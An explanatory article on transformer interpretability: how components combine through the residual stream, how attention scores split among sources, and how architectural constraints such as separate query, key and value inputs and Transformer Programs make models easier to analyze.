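# Designing transformers for interpretability through architectural constraints on components

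## Why is it hard to tell which parts of a transformer affect which?

A transformer is a kind of neural network, and almost all current language models are transformers. Given some text, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and repeating that step produces writing. Engineers choose the model's arithmetic and training procedure, but training sets the weights, which are the millions or billions of numbers used in that arithmetic. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to use those weights and the intermediate results of a run to work out how a model arrives at its output.

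Most interpretability researchers study finished models without changing their design. Others restrict what some of a model's parts can read, compute or write, before or during training, hoping to make the trained model easier to analyze. Such a restriction is called an *architectural constraint*. Researchers accept these constraints because some aspects of the standard transformer design are hard to analyze.

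### The standard design

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in a way that much later work follows. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. A lookup table called the embedding turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in a typical small model). Each position in the text then has its own running vector, called the *residual stream*, and each later step of the model adds to it.

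Attention layers and feed-forward layers take turns adding to the vector. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one position in the text to another. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, usually four times as long, passes each number (a "neuron") through a simple nonlinear function, and uses a second matrix to return the result to the original length. From here on, *component* means one attention head or one feed-forward layer. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, has 144 attention heads (12 in each of 12 attention layers) and 12 feed-forward layers.

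Components read a rescaled copy of the stream. To keep training stable, layer normalisation produces this copy by subtracting the average of the numbers in the vector, dividing by their spread, and applying a learned scale and shift. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into one score, or logit, per vocabulary entry. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

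Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the contents of the stream after layer $L$ as one sum:

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(a^{(\ell)} + m^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Here $x^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $a^{(\ell)}$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $\ell$, and $m^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the feed-forward layer. Nothing else changes the stream, and every component passes information to every later one through it.

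### One attention head

A head holds four weight matrices. Three of them turn the stream $x_i$ at position $i$ into a query (what this position looks for), a key (what it offers for matching) and a value (the content that the head copies if there is a match):

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_i = W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights that add up to one:

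$$A_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The fourth matrix, $W_O$, carries the weighted average of the values back to the full length of the stream, and the head adds the result at position $i$:

$$\mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Elhage and colleagues then substitute the definitions and regroup the matrices, which gives $q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j$ and $\mathrm{out}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j$. Queries, keys and values no longer appear separately, and two matrix products remain. The product $W_Q^\top W_K$, called the *QK circuit*, alone determines which positions the head attends to. The product $W_O W_V$, called the *OV circuit*, alone determines what content moves and what the head writes at the destination.

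The split between the QK and OV circuits explains at least one odd behaviour. In one-layer, attention-only models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Any such head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit links the current word ("in" or "at") back to "keep", and the OV circuit links "keep" to the candidates "mind" and "bay", but no part of the head handles all three words at once.

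A single head is fairly easy to analyze given its input, but that input becomes harder to interpret in later layers. In the first layer, $x_i$ is just the embedding of a token, while in the tenth it is the sum of the outputs of more than a hundred components.

### Why a sum hides its sources

Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers and the embedding is zero. Head A writes (2, 1) and head B writes (1, 2), so the stream holds (3, 3). The query weights of a later head, C, add the two numbers to get 6.

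In a different model, A might write (3, 0) and B (0, 3), or A might write (4, −1) and B (−1, 4). In each case the stream holds (3, 3), C gets 6, and everything downstream is identical. There are four unknowns and only two known numbers, so inspecting the stream or C can't reveal what A and B each wrote.

Unlike head C, an analyst can record the outputs of A and B before the model adds them up. Because C's query is a weighted sum, she can also divide the 6 exactly into 3 from A and 3 from B. But the computation then becomes nonlinear. Suppose the 6 goes into a neuron that subtracts 4 and outputs zero if the result is negative. With both heads present, the neuron outputs 2. Removing either head reduces this to 0, so each head accounts for all of the output, and the two effects add up to twice the output. Softmax in the attention layers causes similar difficulties. So does layer normalisation,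 which divides by a spread computed from the whole stream, so the size of A's contribution after normalisation depends on what B output.

The example works only if the two vectors overlap. If A could write only the first number and B only the second, a number's position in the vector would show which component wrote it. Elhage and colleagues point out that real heads could behave like this, since each one handles 64 or 128 dimensions in a stream of hundreds or thousands. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that they do, and the stream has limited room. Halfway through a 50-layer model, it has to carry the output of about a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions. They also saw hints that some components read what earlier ones wrote and add its negative, which erases it. The individual numbers in the stream also have no fixed meaning. If the whole space is rotated, and every matrix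 that touches it is rotated to match, the model behaves exactly as before.

Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, put the obstacle in one phrase: attention and feed-forward outputs accumulate "without distinction".

Multiplying one component's output matrix by a later component's input matrix measures how much the later one *could* read of what the first writes. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, that means checking three inputs (query, key and value) for each of about 9,500 pairs of heads in different layers. Connections are hard to trace even in tiny models. In a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues studied "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. These heads depend on a first-layer head that writes each token's identity into the next position, but their own attention patterns do not show this dependence.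 The original diagram of the connections showed that first-layer head as the only significant source. The team later found a bug in its software, and the corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also draw on another first-layer head.

### Removing parts to see what changes

Researchers usually test whether a component matters by *ablation*, which means replacing its output with something uninformative and observing the result. A *circuit* is the subset of components and connections ("edges") that researchers propose as the mechanism for one behaviour, and they usually test it by ablating everything else.

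In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied which attention heads contribute to one behaviour of GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results. Zero is arbitrary, and later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant. So they replaced outputs with their averages over sentences of the same form containing three unrelated names. This preserves the information that a name appears in a given position but removes which name it is. When they kept 26 heads unchanged and averaged out all the others, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, or 87% of its performance.

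Wang and colleagues doubted that the circuit was a correct account of the model, so they built further tests. Their completeness test removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and checks whether performance drops equally in both. The circuit passed when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst case found sets where the two differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole original effect. Part of the general difficulty is that other heads can take over when some are removed. A smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the full model's performance even though it left out several kinds of head that they knew to be involved, so matching the model's output appears to be a weak test of whether a circuit captures the mechanism.

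*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that the model performs, though Wang and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the match in performance. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst outcome, for instance when a judge is weighing a prediction of reoffending. They argue against using any human judgement to evaluate faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model. They also expect no explanation to be perfectly faithful and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness. Researchers have not settled on how to do this. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*,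 a 2026 thesis, notes that they can only use proxies, that these rest on different assumptions, and that their results can vary across tasks and models.

### Explaining a finished model, or building a readable one

All of this is *post-hoc interpretation*, the analysis of a model that wasn't trained to be understandable. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the classic case against relying on it. An explanation that matched the model completely would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. It can also predict the model's outputs well while misdescribing how the model produces them. Suppose a model forecasts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data Rudin discusses, so a second model that uses race could reproduce most of the forecasts, even though the first model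 doesn't use race. Rudin is discussing separate explanatory models. A circuit made of the model's own heads is closer to the original, but it still replaces most of the network with averages.

The alternative is to build the model so that it computes its output through parts people can read. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this the defining test, requiring the interpretable parts to be used in the computation so that changing them directly changes the output. A claim about such a part should be easier to check because there are fewer other ways the same effect could arise.

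The transformers people use, however, are not built with these constraints. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained constrained transformers at OpenAI for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They acknowledge that their models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. Their models do trade capability for interpretability, though larger models reduce the trade-off. Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, but bases this mostly on tabular data with meaningful columns. Even a perfect explanation of a constrained transformer may therefore describe a model that nobody deploys.

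An architectural constraint doesn't by itself settle which parts affect which, either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as any post-hoc explanation. They had in mind attention weights, which researchers once took to be a built-in explanation of what a model used, until later experiments cast doubt on that view.

### What a design can restrict

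A component reads from the stream, computes something, and writes back. A design can restrict any of the three.

In the two-number example, a restriction on writing would allow A to change only the first number and B only the second. The stream (3, 3) could then have been produced in only one way. A restriction on reading might let C read only the first number, in which case B could not affect C directly, whatever weights training produces. A restriction on computing could require the neuron with the threshold to be linear, so that the contributions of A and B would add.

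The Dual-Stream Transformer restricts both writing and reading. Kerce and Fox split the residual stream in two. Only attention writes to the *token stream*, which starts from the embeddings, and only feed-forward layers write to the *context stream*, which starts from zero. Heads take their values from the token stream alone, but their queries and keys come from the sum of the two streams, so it is still hard to tell which components affect where a head attends. Gao and colleagues instead force most weights to be exactly zero, about 999 in 1,000 in their sparsest models, so that each neuron reads from and writes to only a few places in the residual stream.

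Barez and colleagues describe the softmax linear unit as an early cautionary case of restricting how a model computes. It replaces the usual nonlinear function in feed-forward layers and multiplies each neuron's value by that neuron's softmax share, so that one strong neuron suppresses the rest. More neurons came to represent a single recognisable concept, but the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of concepts in their small values, which a later layer normalisation could scale back up.

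Similarly, restricting which numbers components can read and write doesn't fully control which components affect each other. Even if components A and B write to separate numbers and component C reads only A's, information from B can still reach C through a component in between that reads both numbers and writes to A's.

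## What becomes visible when query, key and value have separate inputs?

In an ordinary transformer, a head computes its query, key and value from the same sum of earlier outputs, so an earlier component can affect the head through any of the three. An analyst can mathematically split that sum back into its parts, separately for the query, key and value.

### Splitting a score into pairs of sources

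Take a head in the seventh layer of GPT-2 small, and count the output of each earlier attention or feed-forward layer as one source. The head reads a sum of 13 vectors: the embedding, six attention outputs and six feed-forward outputs. Write $c_{a,i}$ for what source $a$ wrote at position $i$, and leave layer normalisation aside for now:

$$x_i = \sum_{a=0}^{12} c_{a,i}$$

Before the softmax, the head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is the query at $i$ times the key at $j$, divided by $\sqrt{d}$. Both contain the sum, so substituting it gives

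$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{a=0}^{12} \sum_{b=0}^{12} c_{a,i}^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, c_{b,j}$$

Every source on the query side meets every source on the key side, which makes 13 × 13 = 169 terms. The value contains the sum only once, so it has 13 terms:

$$v_j = \sum_{b=0}^{12} W_V\, c_{b,j}$$

Each term in the score comes from a pair of sources, one in the query and one in the key, so dividing the score among single sources takes some care. Suppose queries and keys are single numbers, and two sources supply 2 and 1 to the query, and 3 and −1 to the key. The score is 3 × 2 = 6, the sum of the four terms 6, −2, 3 and −1. The first key source's contribution depends on the query. It is 9 with the whole query in place, but only 3 if the first query source is removed.

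The table of terms also grows quickly. If each head counts as its own source, a head in the last layer of GPT-2 small has 144 sources (132 heads, 11 feed-forward layers and the embedding), and its score for one pair of positions has 20,736 terms.

### Where the sum stops being exact

Layer normalisation is an obstacle only because it divides by the spread, which depends on all 13 vectors. Elhage and colleagues point out that subtracting the average is a fixed linear operation, and that an analyst can merge the learned scale and shift into the neighbouring weights. The shift then acts like one more source that is the same on every input.

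For a single recorded run, the analyst can divide every term by the spreads that the model used, and the terms still add up to the score. But she can't use these terms to predict correctly what happens when she removes a source, because the removal also changes the spread. If the removal halves the spread, the contributions of the other 12 sources double.

Softmax causes more trouble because it compares positions with each other. Adding the same amount to every position's score changes nothing, so the largest of the 169 terms may not affect where the head attends. A term's effect also depends on the other positions' scores. Raising one score by 1 multiplies that position's odds by about 2.7, which increases its share of the attention from 50% to 73%, but only from 99% to 99.6%.

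One quantity does remain additive. The logarithm of the ratio between two attention weights equals the difference between the two scores:

$$\ln \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

That difference is a sum of 169 differences, one for each pair of sources. So, given the recorded spreads, the split can explain exactly why a head attended to one position more than to another, but it can't assign each source a share of the attention weight.

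To analyse the value side, Elhage and colleagues avoid the softmax's nonlinearity by running the model twice. They record all the attention weights in the first run and hold them fixed in the second. In an attention-only model without layer normalisation, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. This shows what content the heads moved, but not why they attended where they did. Feed-forward layers remain nonlinear even with attention fixed, so their outputs can be treated as sources but can't be split further.

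### Three ways for heads to combine

Elhage and colleagues use the word composition for a head that reads what an earlier head wrote. In *query composition* the earlier output enters through the later head's query, in *key composition*, through its key, and in *value composition* through its value. They measure each kind from the weights alone. For key composition between an earlier head 1 and a later head 2, with $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, the measure is

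$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)} \rVert\, \lVert W_{OV}^{(1)} \rVert}$$

where the bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. They then subtract the value they would expect from random matrices of the same shape. Query composition uses the transpose of $W_{QK}^{(2)}$, and value composition uses $W_{OV}^{(2)}$.

Query and key composition change where the later head attends. In value composition, the later head moves content that the earlier head has already moved, and Elhage and colleagues call the combination a "virtual attention head". For example, if two heads each copy from the previous position, together they copy from two positions back, although neither attends that far.

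The induction head shows why it helps to separate the query, key and value inputs. Suppose a text contains "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, and the model should continue with "Sally". In the first layer, a head that attends to the previous token copies "Aunt" into the position of "Sally". In the second layer, the induction head's query at the later "Aunt" comes from that token's own embedding, and its key at "Sally" comes from the previous-token head. Both hold "Aunt", so they match. The value at "Sally" comes from the embedding of "Sally", which the induction head copies forward. In the table of score terms, the match appears in the entry for the embedding on the query side and the previous-token head on the key side. A diagram that only joined the two heads with a line would not show that the first head helps the second locate "Sally" but supplies none of the content it copies.

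Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words usually follow each other doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier copy of the current one. The weights were also consistent with the account, since the combined matrix for matching a token with itself and the one for copying it both had mostly positive eigenvalues, as expected of matrices that map tokens onto themselves. When Elhage and colleagues removed the effect of all the virtual heads at once but kept the attention weights fixed, the loss hardly changed. Heads in that small model therefore combined mainly by influencing each other's attention, though Elhage and colleagues expect virtual heads to matter more in larger models.

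### Applying the split to finished models

None of this requires a new design. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on sequences from Markov chains, random processes where the next state depends only on the current one. They first drew the model as six blocks: the embedding, two attention layers, two feed-forward layers and the final readout. Each block can read from every earlier block, so the number of possible sources rises from one for the first attention layer to five for the readout, giving 15 edges in total.

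They then gave the query and the key of each attention layer their own nodes, which receive inputs but send nothing on. They also divided the second attention layer's output into three parts, according to whether the copied content came from the embedding, the first attention layer or the first feed-forward layer. The new graph has 23 edges:

| Receiving part | Edges |
|---|---|
| Query and key of the first attention layer | 2 |
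| First feed-forward layer | 2 |
| Query and key of the second attention layer | 6 |
| Second feed-forward layer | 6 |
| Final readout | 7 |

To find out which edges mattered, they went one edge at a time, replacing what it carried with its average over 512 sequences and measuring how much the predictions changed. They kept the original spread in layer normalisation so the contributions stayed additive, but this leaves out the rescaling that a real removal would cause.

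The extra detail helps distinguish two mechanisms. When trained on many chains, the model learned to look up which states had followed the current one earlier in the sequence, as an induction head does. When trained on few, it learned to identify which training chain had produced the sequence. In both cases the second attention layer takes input from the first feed-forward layer, so the 15-edge graph would show the same connection. But the attention layer uses that input to match positions in the first case, while in the second it attends broadly and averages the content. Gibson and colleagues checked the second account by moving the attention layer's output from one sequence into another. The model's predictions then fitted the chain that had produced the first sequence.

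In the induction circuit they found, the query, key and value all ran mainly through the first feed-forward layer. An induction head doesn't need that layer, so knowing the textbook mechanism would not have been enough to predict the circuit's edges.

#### Scoring connections in larger models

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) extended the split to larger models with a procedure called UNPACK. UNPACK divides the predicted token's logit among the components that wrote to the last position. It then passes each component's share back to the earlier components that supplied its inputs, until all the shares reach the embeddings. It holds attention weights, neuron activations and the spread used in layer normalisation at their recorded values, so it needs only one run of the model.

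UNPACK splits a head's score once by key source, keeping the query whole, and once by query source, keeping the key whole, which avoids a full table of query-key pairs. It also splits the value by source. Each of these three branches gets a third of the head's credit. That fraction is chosen, not measured, so UNPACK can rank the sources within a branch but can't establish whether a head depends more on its query or on its key.

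Chen and colleagues also score how strongly one component affects the attention of a later head. The score is the standard deviation of the component's key-side contribution across positions, since adding the same amount at every position doesn't change the softmax output. They tested these scores on five Pythia language models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each chosen component, they subtracted its output from the input of every later attention layer and measured how much worse the model predicted held-out text. They separately repeated this for every later feed-forward layer. Within a layer, the rank correlation between the score and the worsening in prediction averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for feed-forward layers, depending on the model.

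These correlations are strong across a 40-fold range of sizes, but Chen and colleagues tested only five components per layer, chosen to span the range of scores. Randomly chosen components would probably have been harder to rank. The attention test also removes a component from queries, keys and values together, so it supports the overall scores but doesn't test whether UNPACK assigns a connection to the right input.

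By replacing activations along individual paths in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues had identified whether several connections in their circuit fed a query, key or value. "Name mover" heads copy a name to the output. "S-inhibition" heads suppress the repeated name by changing the name movers' queries. The S-inhibition heads get their values from heads that detect the repetition, and induction heads get their keys from previous-token heads. Chen and colleagues ran UNPACK on the same model with 100 sentences about Mary and John, and checked how high the expected senders ranked among all the heads feeding a given input.

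| Receiving heads | Input | Sending heads | Median rank, first-layer heads excluded | Median rank, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | query | S-inhibition | 1 | 3 |
| Name movers | key | S-inhibition | 10 | 21 |
| S-inhibition | value | induction | 2 | 5 |
| S-inhibition | value | duplicate-token | 1 | 1 |
| Induction | key | previous-token | 3 | 7 |

The second row, included for comparison, shows a connection that Wang and colleagues had not claimed, and UNPACK ranks it low. With only a single score for each pair of heads, the two rows would be indistinguishable. However, the rankings look this good only when Chen and colleagues leave out the first-layer heads, which receive a lot of credit on any sentence.

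Chen and colleagues investigated this with control sentences in which no name repeats, so the circuit isn't needed. One head that detects repetition supplied 4.4% of the credit reaching the S-inhibition heads on the original sentences, but only 0.2% on the controls. The first-layer heads still appeared in nearly every ranking. The researchers conclude that these heads act like a constant, contributing to every prediction without being specific to the task. Seeing this required a matched set of control sentences, which doesn't exist for many tasks. A large term in the sum is therefore a weak reason to include a component in a circuit.

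#### From components to features

Knowing that one head feeds another's key doesn't show what the key contains. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) applied the same algebra with features as the sources. They trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active directions from a large learned set. Researchers call these directions features and label them by the text that activates them. The attention score then becomes a sum over pairs of features, plus terms for a constant bias and for whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. Kamath and colleagues call this "QK attribution" and used it on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku.

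The researchers' earlier method held attention weights fixed. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and ends in "Aunt", it showed only that the model answered "Sally" because heads had copied the name from the earlier mention. The new terms show why those heads attended there. The heads respond to names in general and, more specifically, to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" feature from the keys of the relevant heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

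This mechanism is looser than the exact token matching in the two-layer model. The heads that carry "Aunt" forward to "Sally" also rely on content, because their queries contain "first name" features and their keys contain features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr.". Kamath and colleagues found two separate matches when the text contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary". "Mary" in the query matched "token after Mary" in the key, and the features for aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms between the two matches were weak, so most entries in the table of pairs were close to zero in this case.

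In another example, the attention score explains almost all of the difference between two answers. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Heads copy rather similar, generic information from the word "banana" in both cases, so this information does little to explain why the answers differ. But different heads copy it in each case. In what Kamath and colleagues call concordance heads, "yellow" in the query raises the score when paired with "banana" in the key, and "red" lowers it. In discordance heads, "red" raises the score and "yellow" lowers it. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The same heads seem to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

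Kamath and colleagues list several gaps in the method. It explains scores but not the competition between positions, so an analyst still has to search by hand for why a head did *not* attend somewhere. Many models also encode position by rotating queries and keys, which affects the score without appearing in the residual stream. In a multiple-choice example, heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature there. The researchers could not trace how the model had worked out which answer was correct, because the inputs from other tokens were in the part that the autoencoder had not reproduced.

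The terms are also hard to interpret when the features themselves are mixed together. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) trained single heads to match two known variables in an artificial task. They compared queries with keys that matched on one variable and with keys that did not, and used the difference to locate that variable in the head's query and key spaces. This recovered the right number of dimensions for both variables as long as the head had enough dimensions to hold them. Swapping the recovered parts of two keys also moved the attention from one position to the other. When the head had too few dimensions for both variables, it represented them in overlapping directions, and parts of one variable interacted with parts of the other. Separating the query from the key doesn't undo this mixing, because it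 happens inside each of them.

### Building the separation into the model

In all of these studies, the query, key and value still read one shared vector. In *MUDDFormer*, Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2025) gave each a separate input to improve performance. They argue that a single residual stream becomes a bottleneck in deep models, and they wanted later layers to have direct access to earlier ones.

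In their design, each block (an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer) receives four inputs: one for queries, one for keys, one for values, and one that continues the residual stream. Each input is a weighted sum of the outputs of all earlier blocks, counting the embedding as block 0. At position $t$, the query input after block $i$ is

$$\bar{X}^{Q}_i[t] = \sum_{j=0}^{i} A^{Q}_{ij}[t]\; X_j[t]$$

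where $X_j$ is the output of block $j$ and $A^{Q}_{ij}[t]$ is a single number. The keys, values and residual have their own weights. A small network computes all of these weights afresh at each position from the latest block's output, and adds a learned constant. At the start of training, each input has a weight of 1 on the latest block and 0 on all the others, so the model begins as an ordinary transformer.

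Xiao and colleagues estimate that the models perform as well as ordinary transformers trained with 1.8 to 2.4 times as much computation. With the new connections, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model predicted text as well as the ordinary 6.9-billion-parameter version. The connections added 0.23% to the smaller model's parameters and, by the researchers' calculation, 0.4% to its computation. In practice, training slowed by more than that, running at 84% to 96% of the usual speed across three model sizes.

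Separate inputs account for part of the gain. In models with 405 million parameters, weights that varied by position but were the same for all four inputs gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 11.09, compared with 11.68 for the ordinary model. Separate weights for each input brought it down to 10.83, and moving parameters from early to late feed-forward layers gave 10.77. Xiao and colleagues then returned one input at a time to an ordinary residual connection:

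| Input returned to an ordinary connection | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 10.77 |
| Query | 10.89 |
| Key | 10.90 |
| Value | 11.05 |
| Residual | 11.14 |

The paper concludes that the value benefits most from the new connections. This is true among the three attention inputs, but removing the residual's connections did more damage than removing the value's.

The learned weights fit that result. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the four inputs developed different patterns. In most layers, the value input has a prominent weight on the first block's output, and this weight varies considerably across positions. Xiao and colleagues interpret it as a long-range channel that brings low-level information directly to heads in later layers. The key and query inputs did not develop this pattern, although they could have, which suggests that heads benefit from copying fairly raw content while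 using more processed information to determine where to attend.

The weights on later blocks make sense only in combination, not as a wiring diagram, because each $X_j$ is the full output of a block, including the residual it received. The output of block 5 already contains what blocks 1 to 4 passed along, so a weight of 1 on $X_5$ alone includes everything up to that point. Even with an ordinary residual connection between blocks 4 and 5, isolating what block 5 added would take a weight of 1 on $X_5$ and −1 on $X_4$. A large weight on the first block is easier to interpret, since little comes before it.

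The weights also apply to a whole attention layer, so they don't distinguish between its heads. They don't replace the table of score terms either. If a block has 13 earlier outputs as sources, the score is still a sum of 169 terms, each now multiplied by one query weight and one key weight. A large key weight has no effect if the head's key matrix maps that source's output to zero.

#### Keeping outputs in fixed places

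*Delta Slot-Stack 236M*, the model card for a 2026 hobby project, describes a language model that keeps the outputs of its attention layers separate. Each of the ten attention layers writes to its own slot, which no later layer overwrites. Within a slot, each of the ten heads always occupies the same 128 numbers, so an analyst can look up any head's output at the end of a run, exactly as the head wrote it. Each feed-forward layer has a separate block of weights for each earlier slot, so setting one block to zero cuts only that layer's connection to that slot. Only the feed-forward layers have these blocks, so the design separates sources but does not give query, key and value separate inputs.

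Even with such clean connections, cutting them one at a time understated their combined effect. In the eighth feed-forward layer, zeroing any single block raised the loss by 0.003 to 0.016. If these effects added up, zeroing all eight would raise it by at most about 0.13, but it rose by 0.571, because the blocks could compensate for one another. The project had also logged the relative size of each block's weights during training, and these sizes did not match the effects of removal. MUDDFormer's published patterns are also averages of weight sizes, which is a reason for caution there too.

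According to the card, nobody trained an ordinary model of the same size for comparison, so it is unclear whether the design made anything easier to find. In a smaller test with 48 million parameters, a model with this design had a loss 0.07 higher than a standard transformer's, and training became unstable with 24 layers.

#### What the architecture adds

An ordinary transformer already permits most of the separation that these designs build in. An analyst can compute every term of the attention score from a recorded run, and Gibson and colleagues removed single sources from the query or the key alone without changing the model's design. MUDDFormer lets training choose a different mixture of layers for each of the query, key and value inputs. This evidently helps prediction and gives analysts a few more numbers to inspect, but it adds connections, and an interpretable design would need to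 remove them.

If a query can read only two sources and a key only three, the score has six terms instead of 169. This holds for every input and any trained weights, so an analyst doesn't have to measure the other 163 terms and decide which are small enough to ignore. Some designs keep many sources but reduce each connection between heads to one entry in a routing table. The strictest designs use one-hot selection, where each query, key or value reads exactly one variable, so the score has a single term.

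## Can each head be made to name the variables it reads?

One-hot selection helps only if the residual stream is divided into separate quantities. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) trains transformers that combine one-hot selection with a stream in which every number belongs to one named variable. Software can then convert the trained model into a Python program.

### Writing transformers as code

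The mapping between transformers and code comes from RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing), a small programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers*. A RASP program starts with two sequences, the tokens and their positions, and builds new sequences of the same length. Some operations work on each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does. Two others, "select" and "aggregate", move information between positions. Select compares the query at every position with the key at every position and marks the pairs that satisfy a condition. Aggregate then averages the values at the marked positions. Together they work like an attention head, but with yes-or-no marks instead of attention weights.

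For example, a program can reverse a word of length $n$ by selecting position $n - 1 - i$ for each position $i$ (counting from 0) and aggregating the tokens there. On "hey", position 0 receives the letter at position 2, and the result is "yeh".

Weiss and colleagues described what a transformer could compute. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) then wrote *Tracr*, a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a working transformer, so that researchers can test interpretability methods on a model whose mechanism they already know. Tracr gives each variable in the program its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream, so writing to one variable leaves the others unchanged. One of their programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 numbers: 12 for the input, one for whether the current token is "x", and one for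 the fraction.

Tracr starts from code that a person wrote. Friedman and colleagues instead wanted to train weights on data and then read off the code. They saw no clear way to do this for an arbitrary transformer, so they restricted training to weights that correspond to a program. They call the resulting models Transformer Programs.

### Gates, predicates and addresses

In the basic version, every variable is categorical, with $k$ possible values. The stream stores each variable as $k$ numbers, one of which is 1 and the rest 0. Each position starts with two variables, the token and the position itself.

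Each head has three gates, $\pi_Q$, $\pi_K$ and $\pi_V$. If the stream holds $m$ variables, a gate is a list of $m$ numbers, again with a single 1, and it fixes the corresponding weight matrix. For the query,

$$W_Q = \begin{bmatrix} \pi_{Q,1} I_k & \pi_{Q,2} I_k & \cdots & \pi_{Q,m} I_k \end{bmatrix}$$

where $I_k$ is the identity matrix, which copies its input. Multiplying the stream by $W_Q$ therefore returns an exact copy of one variable and ignores the rest. If the third of three variables is the output of an earlier head, then $\pi_K = (0, 0, 1)$ means that this head takes its keys from that output and from nothing else.

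Next, the head needs a rule for which queries match which keys. This is the predicate matrix $P$, a $k \times k$ table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row. When the query variable has the value $a$ at position $i$ and the key variable has the value $b$ at position $j$, the score is just one entry of the table:

$$s_{ij} = P_{ab}$$

Each query value matches exactly one key value, though several query values can match the same key value. An analyst can read the complete matching rule from the table without running the model on any text.

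The head then attends only to the nearest match, or to the first token of the text if nothing matches. This restriction, known as hard attention, keeps the variables categorical because the head always copies one of the $k$ allowed values. Averaging "a" and "b" would produce a value that is neither letter.

Finally, the model appends the head's output to the stream as a new variable instead of adding it to what is there. In the two-number example from earlier, this amounts to giving heads A and B a number each. After $L$ layers of $H$ heads, each position stores

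$$(2 + L \times H) \times k$$

numbers. A model with two layers, one head per layer and $k = 10$ ends up with $(2 + 2 \times 1) \times 10 = 40$. The formula also shows why nobody builds large models this way. With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small and one value for each of about 50,000 vocabulary entries, the stream would need some 7.3 million numbers per position, compared with 768 in the real model.

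Friedman and colleagues partly avoid this drawback on ordinary text by learning to describe each word with a few categorical variables that have 32 or 64 values each. They also add two other kinds of component. A counting head uses the same sort of predicate table but outputs the number of matches. A feed-forward layer is an ordinary small network that reads two variables and writes one. With $k = 8$, it has only 64 possible categorical inputs, so software can try them all and replace the network with a lookup table. After the last layer, a linear classifier chooses the answer by adding up a weight for each value of each variable, and these learned weights remain in the program as a table of numbers.

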